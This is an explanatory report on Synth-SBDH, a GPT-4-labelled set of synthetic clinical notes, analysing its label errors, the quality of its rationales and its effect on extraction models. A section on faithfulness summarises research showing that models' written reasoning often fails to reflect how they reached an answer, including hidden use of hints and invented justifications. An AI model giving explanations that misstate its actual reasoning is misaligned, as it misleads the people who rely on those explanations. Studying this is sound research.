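GPT-4's labels for housing insecurity and social isolation were usually right but incomplete. In one note about a woman in a homeless shelter, it marked the shelter and the loss of her job but missed "could not afford rent". Pain was the easiest category to label, probably because notes tend to use the word itself. But pain is one of the two categories that are not SBDH, so its high score is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 labels social factors.

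One of the reviewed notes reads, "Patient was in prison for five years due to drug trafficking." GPT-4 labelled "drug trafficking" as substance abuse, and the experts changed the label to legal problems. The definition of substance abuse covers the use of drugs, and a person can sell drugs without using them. An extraction model trained on such labels may learn to treat any mention of drugs as evidence of drug use.

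In the second note, a patient was recently in a car accident and has injuries. GPT-4 labelled "involved in a car accident" as patient disability, on the grounds that the accident might have caused physical trauma. The experts discarded the label as a far-fetched inference. The seeds may have encouraged this sort of guess, because some, such as the one about bus tickets, also require inference, and GPT-4 had only a few examples to show how far such an inference may go.

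In a third error, GPT-4 labelled "prescribed opioids" as substance abuse in a note about a veteran with back pain. This error could harm patients more directly, because a hospital using a model that made the same error could flag patients as drug abusers for taking their medicine as directed.

### An estimate for the training notes

Nobody has reviewed the training set, which has 10,022 labels in 6,136 notes. Because Mitra and colleagues split the notes at random, the error rates from the test set should apply to it approximately:

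- Labels needing change: 10,022 × 428 / 2,906 ≈ 1,480. About 990 of these would need correction and 490 removal.
- Missing labels: 10,022 × 581 / 2,906 ≈ 2,000.

These are estimates, and the first could be off by about 130 in either direction by chance alone. They amount to one faulty label for every four notes and one missing label for every three notes.

The effect of a labelling error depends on the task. Mitra and colleagues did not use the period in their experiments, so a wrong period did not affect their results, although it would mislead a hospital that wanted to separate current from past problems. In multi-label classification, the exact text span doesn't matter either, and a missing label is harmless if another phrase in the note has the same category. For example, the missed phrase about rent changes nothing, because the phrase about the shelter already marks the note as housing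 insecurity.

In named entity recognition, wrong spans and missing labels both affect training. The model learns from every word, and it treats each unmarked word as an example of text without a social factor. If "could not afford rent" were left unmarked, the model would learn to ignore that phrase.

### Random and systematic errors

The effect of label errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. If 100 training notes mention a shelter and ten of them have random wrong labels, the model can still learn from the other 90 that a shelter indicates housing insecurity. If ten notes mention drug trafficking and GPT-4 labels them all as substance abuse, the number of errors is the same, but the model has no correct example of drug trafficking and will probably learn to make the same error.

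GPT-4's errors appear to be largely systematic. The experts changed or discarded 55% of the labels for physical isolation and 2% of those for pain, whereas random errors would affect all categories at similar rates. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) also reports that language models tend to confuse related categories.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured the difference by deliberately corrupting labels. They trained a small model on 2,818 texts from a language model, mostly customer-support messages, and tested it on 1,065 others. With the original labels, its accuracy was 86.9%.

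| Corrupted labels | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each replaced by the most easily confused category | −7.4 |

At a 20% error rate, systematic errors reduced performance more than twice as much as random errors. The result at 10% is within the range expected from chance, which includes losses of up to 1.7 points. The exact figures may not apply to hospital notes, because each row comes from a single training run and the same language model generated both the training and test texts.

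About 15% of the labels in Synth-SBDH need changing, which falls between the experiment's 10% and 20% error levels. Most of these errors seem to be systematic, so they are likely to reduce a model's performance more than random errors, which it could probably tolerate fairly well at this rate. The experiment also didn't test the effect of missing labels, because every text had exactly one answer.

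Generating more notes does not cure systematic errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide the expected error of the trained model into two parts:

Error ≈ KL(P ‖ S) + E[KL(S ‖ M)]

P is the true distribution of labels for a text, S is the distribution of the language model's labels, and M is the trained model's prediction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and E is the average over possible training sets. More training examples bring M closer to S, so the second part shrinks. The first part stays the same because it depends only on how far the language model's labels are from the truth. If a hospital generated ten times as many notes with the same prompt, its extraction model would match GPT-4's labels more closely, including the mistakes.

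Lu and Smith also tested this on real texts, using labels from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. For film reviews, the model trained on these labels did almost as well as with human labels. For political statements, its macro-F fell from 79.4 with human labels to 60.6 with Qwen2.5's, and the results were worst in the rarest categories. This is a concern for SBDH, where the rare categories are often the ones a hospital most needs to find. But GPT-4 is a much stronger labeller than Qwen2.5, so the loss may be smaller.

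### Remedies for label errors

Lu and Smith tried two remedies. The first, filtering by uncertainty, replaced the language model's most uncertain labels with human ones. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's prediction for each text, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each category. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over several categories.

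The second remedy, repeated sampling, was to have the language model label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and to use a human label wherever the answer changed. The table gives the macro-F of the trained model on the two hardest datasets.

| Training labels | Political statements | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Language model | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Language model, filtered by uncertainty | 62.5 | 61.4 |
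| Language model, repeated sampling | 78.0 | 74.1 |

Filtering helped little, since a language model can give a wrong label with high confidence. Repeated sampling brought results nearly back to the level reached with human labels, but it takes several calls per text. People also have to label the texts on which the answers differ, so part of the gain comes from their labels.

Repeated sampling could catch some of the errors in Synth-SBDH by showing reviewers where GPT-4's labels disagree. Each seed was missing from most prompts, so GPT-4 might label a note differently when another prompt included the relevant rule. At the original price per call, labelling all 8,767 notes five times, with 20 notes per call, would have cost roughly $280. But if GPT-4 labelled drug trafficking as substance abuse every time, the labels would agree and nobody would review the note.

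Another approach is to make the extraction model ignore labels that are likely to be wrong during training. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, first showed that a language model's labelling errors carry over to a small model trained on its labels. On a dataset of diseases and chemicals, the language model had an F-score of 74.2 and the small model 71.2, but the same small model reached 85.4 when trained on correct labels. The researchers then used the small model's own predictions and confidence to guess which labels were wrong, and left those words out of the training signal.

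The method worked only when the researchers treated missing labels separately from wrong ones. The best version for each dataset raised the average F-score by 0.8 to 2.0 points, while a single rule for all errors lowered it from 69.6 to 64.4 on the disease and chemical data. When the researchers used the correct labels to remove every error, the score came close to that of clean data, so the difficulty is finding the errors. In Synth-SBDH, missing labels make up 581 of the 1,009 errors in the test set, so the version for missing labels would be the natural one to try.

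Relabelling is meant to correct the errors before training. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers* uses the labels of similar texts to revise doubtful ones, and Khan and Misri cite an average gain of about seven points for this method. The method relies on the similar texts being labelled correctly, so it is unlikely to help if GPT-4 makes the same mistake in all of them.

Khan and Misri had their language model label each text a second time without seeing the first label, and dropped the text if the two labels differed. This is a stricter test than GPT-4's check of its own work, because the model cannot just accept a plausible label. It still misses any error that the model makes both times. A model from a different family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels that had passed this check. The trained model was wrong on 39.9% of the texts with disputed labels, compared with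 12.2% of the rest, so such disagreements are a good guide to which texts human reviewers should check.

Reviewers could also start with the worst categories. The Synth-SBDH training set has only 320 labels for physical isolation. At one minute per label, an expert could check them in under six hours and, at the test-set rate, would find about 175 that need changing. Checking these 3% of the labels would catch 12% of the estimated faulty ones. Missing labels take longer to find because the expert has to read every note. At one minute per note, reading all 6,136 training notes would take one expert about 100 hours and cost around $4,100.

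## How the written rationales are checked and used

A reviewer who doubts a label in Synth-SBDH can read GPT-4's rationale for it and often see where the labelling went wrong. Researchers can also train a small model to write the rationale as well as the label. Mitra and colleagues had experts rate the rationales and separately tested whether training with them improves extraction.

### The rating scale

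The two experts who reviewed the labels in the test set also rated the rationales on a four-point scale.

| Points | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorrect | The rationale is entirely wrong and doesn't fit the note or the definitions. |
| 2 | Incorrect with direct inference | It contains some inference related to a social factor, which makes it sound convincing, or it refers to another annotation, but overall it is wrong. |
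| 3 | Correct with unnecessary, irrelevant or incomplete information | It gets the category and other attributes right, but adds something unsupported, illogical or irrelevant, or omits something important. |
| 4 | Correct | It is entirely correct, with nothing unnecessary or irrelevant. |

The average score was 3.66 out of 4. Mitra and colleagues don't report how many rationales received each score, but the average can be used to estimate how many scored below 4. Each of those lost between one and three points, and the average loss across all the rationales was 0.34, so between 11% and 34% scored below 4. At the same rate, between 1,100 and 3,400 of the 10,022 rationales in the training set would be flawed.

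The rating also depends on the label, because a rationale can score 3 or 4 only if it identifies the right category. The experts changed or discarded about 15% of GPT-4's labels. If the rationales for all of these had scored 2 and the rest 4, the average would have been 3.71, so wrong labels may account for most of the shortfall from 4. This is a rough guess, because some corrections changed only the text span and the rationale could still have been right.

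The experts rewrote every rationale they had rated below 4, and the released test set contains only correct rationales. The test set is a good source of example answers, but judging the whole dataset by it will overestimate the quality of the rationales in the training set.

### Three faulty rationales

In the note about the veteran with back pain, GPT-4 labelled "prescribed opioids" as substance abuse and gave the reason, "The patient has been provided with prescription medication for pain management." This is true, but it describes legitimate treatment and would be a good rationale for the pain category, which includes pain management. One of the seeds includes the rule that prescription drugs count as substance abuse when a patient uses them "outside their intended use", but most prompts did not include that seed.

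In a second note, a patient has recently moved to a new city and has trouble getting regular healthcare. GPT-4 labelled the move as a transition of care, because moving "can potentially lead to changes in healthcare". That category covers events such as admission, discharge or a change of provider. The note doesn't record any of these, though a patient who moves probably needs a new doctor. The experts considered the rationale vague and inappropriate.

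The third note is about a recently divorced patient who cares for three children while working two jobs. GPT-4 labelled "working two jobs" as job insecurity, with the rationale that one job might not bring in enough money. The experts chose financial insecurity. GPT-4's label has some basis, since the definition of job insecurity includes underemployment. But its rationale is about income, and nothing in the note suggests that either job is at risk.

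The opioid and two-jobs rationales both fit another category better than the one GPT-4 chose. Software could look for such mismatches by removing the label and any category names from each rationale, then asking a second model which category it supports. This would probably miss the error about the new city, because that rationale supports the label GPT-4 chose. A reviewer has to compare that rationale with the note and the definition.

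Rationales can also show that an unexpected label is sound. GPT-4 gave a social worker's help with a prescription plan the label "barriers to care", with presence "no". Its rationale was that the help had enabled the patient to understand the plan, which suggests that no barrier remained. The experts approved, although the prompt had no such example.

### What the rating leaves untested

A rationale can have three separate properties:

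- **It is convincing.** It reads like a sensible explanation.
- **It supports the label.** What it states is true of the note, and the category follows from it under the definitions.
- **It is faithful.** It reflects what actually led the model to the label.

The rationale about the new city is fairly convincing but does not support its label. A rationale can also be convincing and support its label without being faithful. Suppose GPT-4 labels "lives in a shelter" as housing insecurity and explains that a shelter is not a stable home. The experts would give this 4 points. But GPT-4 wrote both the note and the label, and it may have chosen housing insecurity as its next topic before writing the note. In that case, it wrote the note to fit the label, and the rationale is wrong to suggest that it inferred the label from the note.

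The experts could judge whether the rationale was convincing and supported the label by comparing it with the note and the definitions. They had no information about how GPT-4 arrived at the label, so their average rating of 3.66 does not measure faithfulness. The ratings in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025), a study of depression posts on Reddit, do not measure it either. Its raters judged whether a rationale agreed with the post, kept to its facts and met diagnostic standards.

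A rationale needs to be faithful if someone wants to use it to predict how the model will label other notes, but not if a reviewer only wants to know whether a mention of a shelter justifies the label. In the opioid case, the word "opioids" may have triggered the label, but the rationale mentions only "prescription medication". Researchers could test this by replacing "opioids" with "ibuprofen" and asking GPT-4 for a new label, but few still have access to the version used.

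### Tests of faithfulness

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models. They gave each model 150 medical exam questions and asked for an answer and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. In one question about a newborn, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

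That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. A medical case often contains several clues that point to the same answer, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it. Chance has the opposite effect. Answers changed more often on questions where the model gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly, and some of those answers would have changed anyway.

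Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. A second model received the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

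Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 76% is a gain of 6/30, or 20%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide but left most of the prediction errors. About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason to keep GPT-4's original rationales for studying its labels, even where a newer model or an expert could write better ones.

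Tests with hints give a less favourable result. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 25% to 39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

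These tests measure different things, and none directly measures how a model reaches its decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, therefore describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. None of the percentages can be applied directly to Synth-SBDH. GPT-4's rationales probably contain some information about how it chose its labels, but readers can't tell which rationales are faithful.

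### Reasoning before the category

GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before the category, so the reasoning could have influenced the label, but the order doesn't guarantee that it did. The reasoning also came too late to affect the choice of text span, and the format required GPT-4 to give that span a category even if none applied. For "prescribed opioids", sound reasoning would have led to no substance abuse label.

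The model may also have settled on the category before it starts to explain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small open-weight models with four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it began reasoning. They used the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers to predict the model's answers to new questions. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, so they could usually predict the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

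On logic puzzles, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also made more difference there, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, which settled on an answer early for easy recall questions but did more genuine reasoning on hard ones. Most SBDH labels seem closer to recall, because a model needs little reasoning to connect "evicted" with housing insecurity. The order is more likely to matter in borderline cases, such as whether unpaid rent is a housing or a financial problem.

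Cox and colleagues also altered the activations to push the models towards the wrong answer. The models often switched answers, then supported the new one with either invented facts or true facts that didn't justify it. The opioid rationale is similar to the second case, since it makes a true statement about treatment and then gives a label that doesn't fit. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen the label before writing the rationale, but it could have made the same error without doing so.

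Nobody has published a comparison of the two orders for Synth-SBDH. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. The order clearly affected one model's predictions but hardly affected another's. Asking for explanations at all can reduce accuracy, according to experiments cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

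The JSON format may matter too. In the mathematical tasks of *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), some models did worse when they had to reason while producing structured output, and recovered when they could reason freely first. Models with spare capacity were not affected. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning inside the JSON structure, so a hospital repeating the process could try letting its model discuss each note in plain text before filling in the fields, which would take little effort.

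### Training a small model on the reasons

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, introduced a version that uses rationales as well as labels. Other researchers had given the small model the rationale as part of its input, but then a large model has to write a rationale for every new text. Hsieh and colleagues instead trained the small model to produce both. A prefix before the text tells it whether to output the label or the rationale, and training minimises a combined loss:

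L = L_label + λ L_rationale

L_label = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L_rationale = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), rᵢ)

xᵢ is one of N texts, yᵢ is its label, rᵢ is its rationale and f is the small model. ℓ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct output. The weight λ sets how much the rationales count, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary fine-tuning. Training on both tasks adjusts the same model, so what it learns from writing rationales can improve its labels. A hospital using the model can ask for the label alone, which takes no extra computing.

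The model produces the label and the rationale separately, so they may disagree. For example, it could label a note as substance abuse but write a rationale that describes pain treatment. Mitra and colleagues scored their small models only on extracted spans and categories, so the quality of the rationales these models write is unknown.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on logical inference, common-sense questions and arithmetic. With rationales from Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, a small model gained between 1.1 and 6.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets. The gains were smaller with rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model, perhaps because those rationales were worse, but they left the effect of rationale quality to future work.

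Mitra and colleagues applied the method to named entity recognition, with three models from Google's T5 family. They trained the models on the synthetic training notes, tested them on the expert-reviewed synthetic notes, and scored them by exact matching of text spans. The table gives the macro-F, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Labels only | Labels and rationales | Gain (points) | p-value |
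|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 54.94 | 55.60 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 54.36 | 54.94 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 53.67 | 54.58 | 0.91 | not given |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rationales had no effect. For FLAN-T5-base, chance could easily explain the gain. The result for T5-base looks stronger, but it depends on the three runs without rationales having almost identical macro-F scores (standard deviation 0.02). The micro-F scores of the same runs varied more (standard deviation 0.30), so the close agreement in macro-F may be luck, and the p-value of 0.01 is probably too low. All three models improved, which is some evidence of a small benefit.

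The experiment does not show whether the benefit extends to real notes. Mitra and colleagues used the synthetic test set because no public collection of real notes had the rationales needed to continue the training on real text. But they could have tested the trained models on the veterans' notes in VA-SBDH, because those notes have exact text spans and the method needs rationales only during training.

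### Why rationales might help

A small model may become more accurate without learning to reason. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small models to write a label and a rationale in one output, varying their order and wording. These are the results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on common-sense questions.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy (%) |
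|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 |

When the label came before the rationale, shuffling the rationale's words hardly reduced the gain. Scrambled words contain no line of argument, so the model must have benefited from the words themselves. A few key words linking the question to the answer worked about as well as the full rationale.

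Distilling step-by-step resembles the label-first arrangement, because the model doesn't write a rationale before the label. Many rationales in Synth-SBDH also name their category, as in "Living in a shelter suggests housing insecurity". Learning to write them may therefore add little beyond extra training on the label. Training T5-base on shuffled rationales would show how much of its small gain depends on their content.

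Other work on medical text suggests that rationales are more useful for teaching a model to find supporting passages than for improving classification. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), small models trained on rationales from Google's Gemini were better than Gemini at finding the passages that support a diagnosis code. For classification, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports that human rationales gave inconsistent improvements and that adding more reports to the training data consistently worked better. A hospital that already has GPT-4's rationales can include them, though training will take somewhat longer. If it would have to pay experts to write or correct rationales, and its aim is accuracy, the money is probably better spent on labelling more notes.

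## What synthetic training notes do to accuracy on real notes

Mitra and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic notes improves a model's accuracy on the real notes of MIMIC-SBDH and VA-SBDH. One small model gained 35 points, while several others gained nothing. Gains were largest where a model did badly without the synthetic notes and where a category had few real examples.

### Training in two stages

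The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 6,136 synthetic training notes, then on the real training notes. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the real training notes alone. They tested both versions on the same real notes and averaged the scores over three training runs.

Before the first stage, they merged related categories in the synthetic notes, which reduced the 15 to 12. For example, social isolation, physical isolation and loss of relationship became one category. For multi-label classification, they turned each note's labels into a row of 12 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every category that applies to the patient. The note about domestic violence and a shelter therefore has two ones. "Denies alcohol" counts as 0 for substance abuse, and so does a note that doesn't mention alcohol. For named entity recognition, they kept only annotations with presence "yes", so the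 model wasn't trained to extract negated mentions.

Training in this order would let a hospital download a model that has completed the first stage and continue training it on a small set of its own labelled notes. The second stage can also correct some of GPT-4's errors, but only if the real notes contain similar cases. If none of them mentions drug trafficking, the model will probably keep labelling it as substance abuse.

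Mitra and colleagues tried two methods of fine-tuning for classification. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer, trained from scratch to turn the model's representation of a note into a yes or no for each category. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains the model to fill a gap in a text, such as "The patient has stable housing: ___". This uses the model's existing ability to predict words, so it often needs fewer training examples.

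The main models were RoBERTa, a general language model from 2019, and Mamba, a newer model with a different design, along with a clinical version of each that was trained further on medical text. They were small, with around 130 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

### The source of the 63.75% figure

On MIMIC-SBDH, prompt-based RoBERTa had a macro-F of 55.64 when trained on real notes alone and 91.11 when trained on synthetic notes first. The gain is 35.47 points, or 63.75% of the lower score, which is the percentage Mitra and colleagues give in their abstract. Micro-F rose much less, from 79.32 to 91.11.

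| Category | Test cases | Real notes only | Synthetic notes first | Rise | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 547 | 87.10 | 90.91 | 3.81 | 3% |
| Housing insecurity | 18 | 0.00 | 94.44 | 94.44 | 67% |
| Financial insecurity | 378 | 79.66 | 93.44 | 13.78 | 10% |
| Isolation or loss of relationship | 154 | 55.79 | 85.64 | 29.85 | 21% |

Two thirds of the rise comes from housing insecurity. This category has only 18 of the 1,097 labels in the test set, but it counts for a quarter of the macro-F. The model's F-score for it was 94.44 in all three runs, which with 18 cases means that it found 17 of them and produced one false positive.

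Trained on real notes alone, RoBERTa found none of the 18 patients in any run. Only 41 of the 4,917 real training notes describe a homeless patient, so a model that always predicts "no" is right 99.2% of the time. The synthetic training set has 602 notes with housing insecurity, about 15 times as many.

Finding 17 patients instead of none is a large improvement, but 18 cases are too few to measure it precisely. The usual confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 74% to 99%. Mitra and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the rise in macro-F, but that seems to reflect only variation between training runs. All the runs used the same 18 patients, who came from the intensive-care units of one hospital.

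RoBERTa also improved on categories other than housing. The average for the other three rose from 74.18 to 90.00, and isolation gained almost 30 points on 154 cases, too large a gain to attribute to chance. The synthetic stage therefore helped RoBERTa with common factors as well as rare ones.

### Stronger models gain less

The next table gives the macro-F of six models on MIMIC-SBDH, all trained with prompt-based fine-tuning. The last column shows the average change over the three categories other than housing. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B are open-weight models from Meta with about three and eight billion parameters. Mitra and colleagues give only overall scores for these two models.

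| Model | Real notes only | Synthetic notes first | Change | Change without housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 55.64 | 91.11 | +35.47 | +15.81 |
| ClinicalRoBERTa | 63.64 | 90.81 | +27.17 | +7.08 |
| Mamba | 85.44 | 89.89 | +4.45 | +0.77 |
| ClinicalMamba | 82.77 | 91.63 | +8.86 | +0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.59 | 88.33 | −0.26 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.94 | 91.02 | +0.08 | – |

Mamba is about the same size as RoBERTa and scored 85.44 when trained on real notes alone. Switching from RoBERTa to Mamba would therefore gain 30 of the 35 points without any synthetic notes. For Mamba and ClinicalMamba, the synthetic notes improved scores for housing but hardly changed them for the other categories. The two Llama models didn't benefit at all, perhaps because they had already learned from their much larger training data how people write about homelessness or unemployment.

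The best argument for synthetic notes is that, after both stages, RoBERTa matched the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, which is about 64 times larger. A clinic with modest computers could therefore get the larger model's accuracy with far less computing power, at least on these notes.

With standard fine-tuning, the gains were smaller. Macro-F rose from 59.27 to 65.05 for RoBERTa and from 61.14 to 66.90 for ClinicalRoBERTa. Mitra and colleagues don't break these scores down by category, but the housing score probably stayed close to zero. RoBERTa had a micro-F of 87.32 after both stages. If its three common categories averaged 87 and housing scored zero, its macro-F would be 65.25, close to the actual 65.05. If the researchers gave the model a new output layer for the second stage, that layer had to learn the housing category again from 41 real examples, which may be why the 602 synthetic housing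 notes seem to have had no effect.

### Longer training as another explanation

The two versions of each model also differed in how long they trained. According to the published settings, the first stage made 40 passes over the synthetic notes and the second made eight over the real ones. If the models trained without synthetic notes had only the eight passes, they processed about 39,000 notes, counting repeats, compared with about 285,000 for the models trained on both.

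Part of the improvement may therefore come from training seven times as long. This would matter most for RoBERTa, whose learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, was 0.00001. The other learning rate in the settings, apparently for Mamba, is 30 times higher. With small steps and few passes, training may have ended before RoBERTa learned to recognise the rarest category. A fairer baseline would train RoBERTa on the real notes until its score on the tuning set stopped improving.

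### Results on the veterans' notes

VA-SBDH is a harder test for synthetic notes because it leaves less room for improvement. It has 12,236 real training examples, about twice the number of synthetic ones, and its rare categories are better represented. The macro-F scores for multi-label classification are as follows.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Real notes only | Synthetic notes first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
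| RoBERTa | Standard | 72.38 | 80.71 | +8.33 |
| ClinicalRoBERTa | Standard | 71.69 | 80.44 | +8.75 |
| RoBERTa | Prompt-based | 80.80 | 82.59 | +1.79 |
| ClinicalRoBERTa | Prompt-based | 80.14 | 81.48 | +1.34 |
| Mamba | Prompt-based | 81.96 | 81.66 | −0.30 |
| ClinicalMamba | Prompt-based | 82.41 | 82.44 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt-based | 87.07 | 86.89 | −0.18 |

With standard fine-tuning, adding synthetic notes raised RoBERTa's score from 72.38 to 80.71. Prompt-based fine-tuning without synthetic notes raised it to 80.80. Combining the two raised it only to 82.59, so their benefits overlap. On these notes, RoBERTa still scored more than four points below Llama 3 8B.

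Named entity recognition, where the model marks the exact words, benefited even less. The next table again gives the macro-F on VA-SBDH, with exact matching of text spans. T5 and FLAN-T5 both write their answers as text, and FLAN-T5 is T5 with extra training in following instructions.

| Model | Real notes only | Synthetic notes first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 67.99 | 67.87 | −0.12 |
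| ClinicalRoBERTa | 66.03 | 66.33 | +0.30 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 64.93 | 66.34 | +1.41 |
| T5-base | 25.44 | 60.73 | +35.29 |

The gains were probably small because 27,865 real annotations had already taught the model most of what it could learn from the synthetic notes. Differences in span length are probably not the main reason. Text spans in Synth-SBDH average almost four words, compared with 1.35 in VA-SBDH, so a model trained first on Synth-SBDH learns to mark longer phrases than VA-SBDH's annotators did. But RoBERTa still fell from 78.22 to 78.08 under relaxed matching, which does not require identical spans. GPT-4's missing labels may also have lowered accuracy somewhat.

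T5's unusually large gain of 35 points was measured against a faulty baseline. Its three runs on real notes averaged 25.44 with a standard deviation of 18.24, so even the best run cannot have scored much above 51, while FLAN-T5 reached 64.93 on the same data. Mitra and colleagues describe T5 as highly unstable on this task. The synthetic stage stabilised T5, but it still scored lower than FLAN-T5 did without synthetic notes, so a hospital with an unstable T5 would do better to replace it.

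### Replacing the synthetic notes with real ones

In one control experiment, Mitra and colleagues replaced Synth-SBDH with MIMIC-SBDH in the first stage of training, then trained on VA-SBDH as before. They made 50 passes over the 4,917 real notes from MIMIC-SBDH, which is almost the same amount of training as 40 passes over the synthetic notes. They report that every model did worse with MIMIC-SBDH, especially with standard fine-tuning, but they don't give the scores.

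This is some evidence that longer training is not the whole explanation, at least for the veterans' notes. If it were, MIMIC-SBDH should have worked equally well.

The comparison with MIMIC-SBDH is weaker evidence that synthetic notes are better than real ones. MIMIC-SBDH has only four categories, and some of their definitions conflict with those of VA-SBDH. Synth-SBDH covers all 12 of VA-SBDH's categories, uses nearly the same definitions and imitates seed examples in the style of veterans' notes. Mitra and colleagues attribute its advantage to wider coverage and better balance. The comparison suggests that matching the categories matters more than having real text. A hospital whose categories differ from the veterans' agency's may benefit less from Synth-SBDH and might do better to generate notes from its own definitions.

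### The benefit shrinks as real data grows

Mitra and colleagues also trained on different-sized subsets of VA-SBDH. The synthetic stage helped most with the smallest subsets, and its benefit faded once the real training notes outnumbered the synthetic ones. Performance was still rising at the largest size, so more data of some kind would probably help. The researchers take this as a reason to build a larger synthetic dataset. But these results come from varying the number of real notes, so they don't prove that ten times as many synthetic notes would have the same effect.

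The number of real examples in each category matters more than the size of the whole dataset. MIMIC-SBDH has thousands of training notes, but synthetic notes still helped Mamba find homeless patients, because it had only 41 real examples of them. The synthetic stage changed Mamba's score by +1.28 points for isolation or loss of relationship (553 real examples), +1.09 for financial insecurity (1,190) and −0.06 for substance abuse (1,848).

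### Earlier results with GPT-3.5 sentences

Guevara and colleagues trained their models in a single stage, with 1,800 synthetic sentences mixed into the real ones. One task was to find any mention of the six factors, including favourable ones such as a steady job, and the other was to find only adverse ones, such as unemployment. They used BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, and four sizes of FLAN-T5. The table gives macro-F as a fraction.

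| Model | Parameters | Any mention: real only | Any mention: with synthetic | Adverse: real only | Adverse: with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 250 million | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 780 million | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

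The two smaller FLAN-T5 models gained the most, by 0.11 to 0.22, and the two larger ones gained 0.05 at most. As with RoBERTa, the models that improved most had done very badly without synthetic data. On the adverse task, FLAN-T5-large scored zero in four of the six categories when trained on real sentences alone, and between 0.17 and 0.54 in those categories when synthetic sentences were added. Its overall score rose to 0.49, still lower than the 0.64 that BERT achieved without synthetic data.

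These averages also include a seventh class, sentences without a social factor, on which nearly every model scored 1.00. That class adds about 0.14 to each macro-F. FLAN-T5-base's score of 0.24 corresponds to an average of 0.11 on the six social factors.

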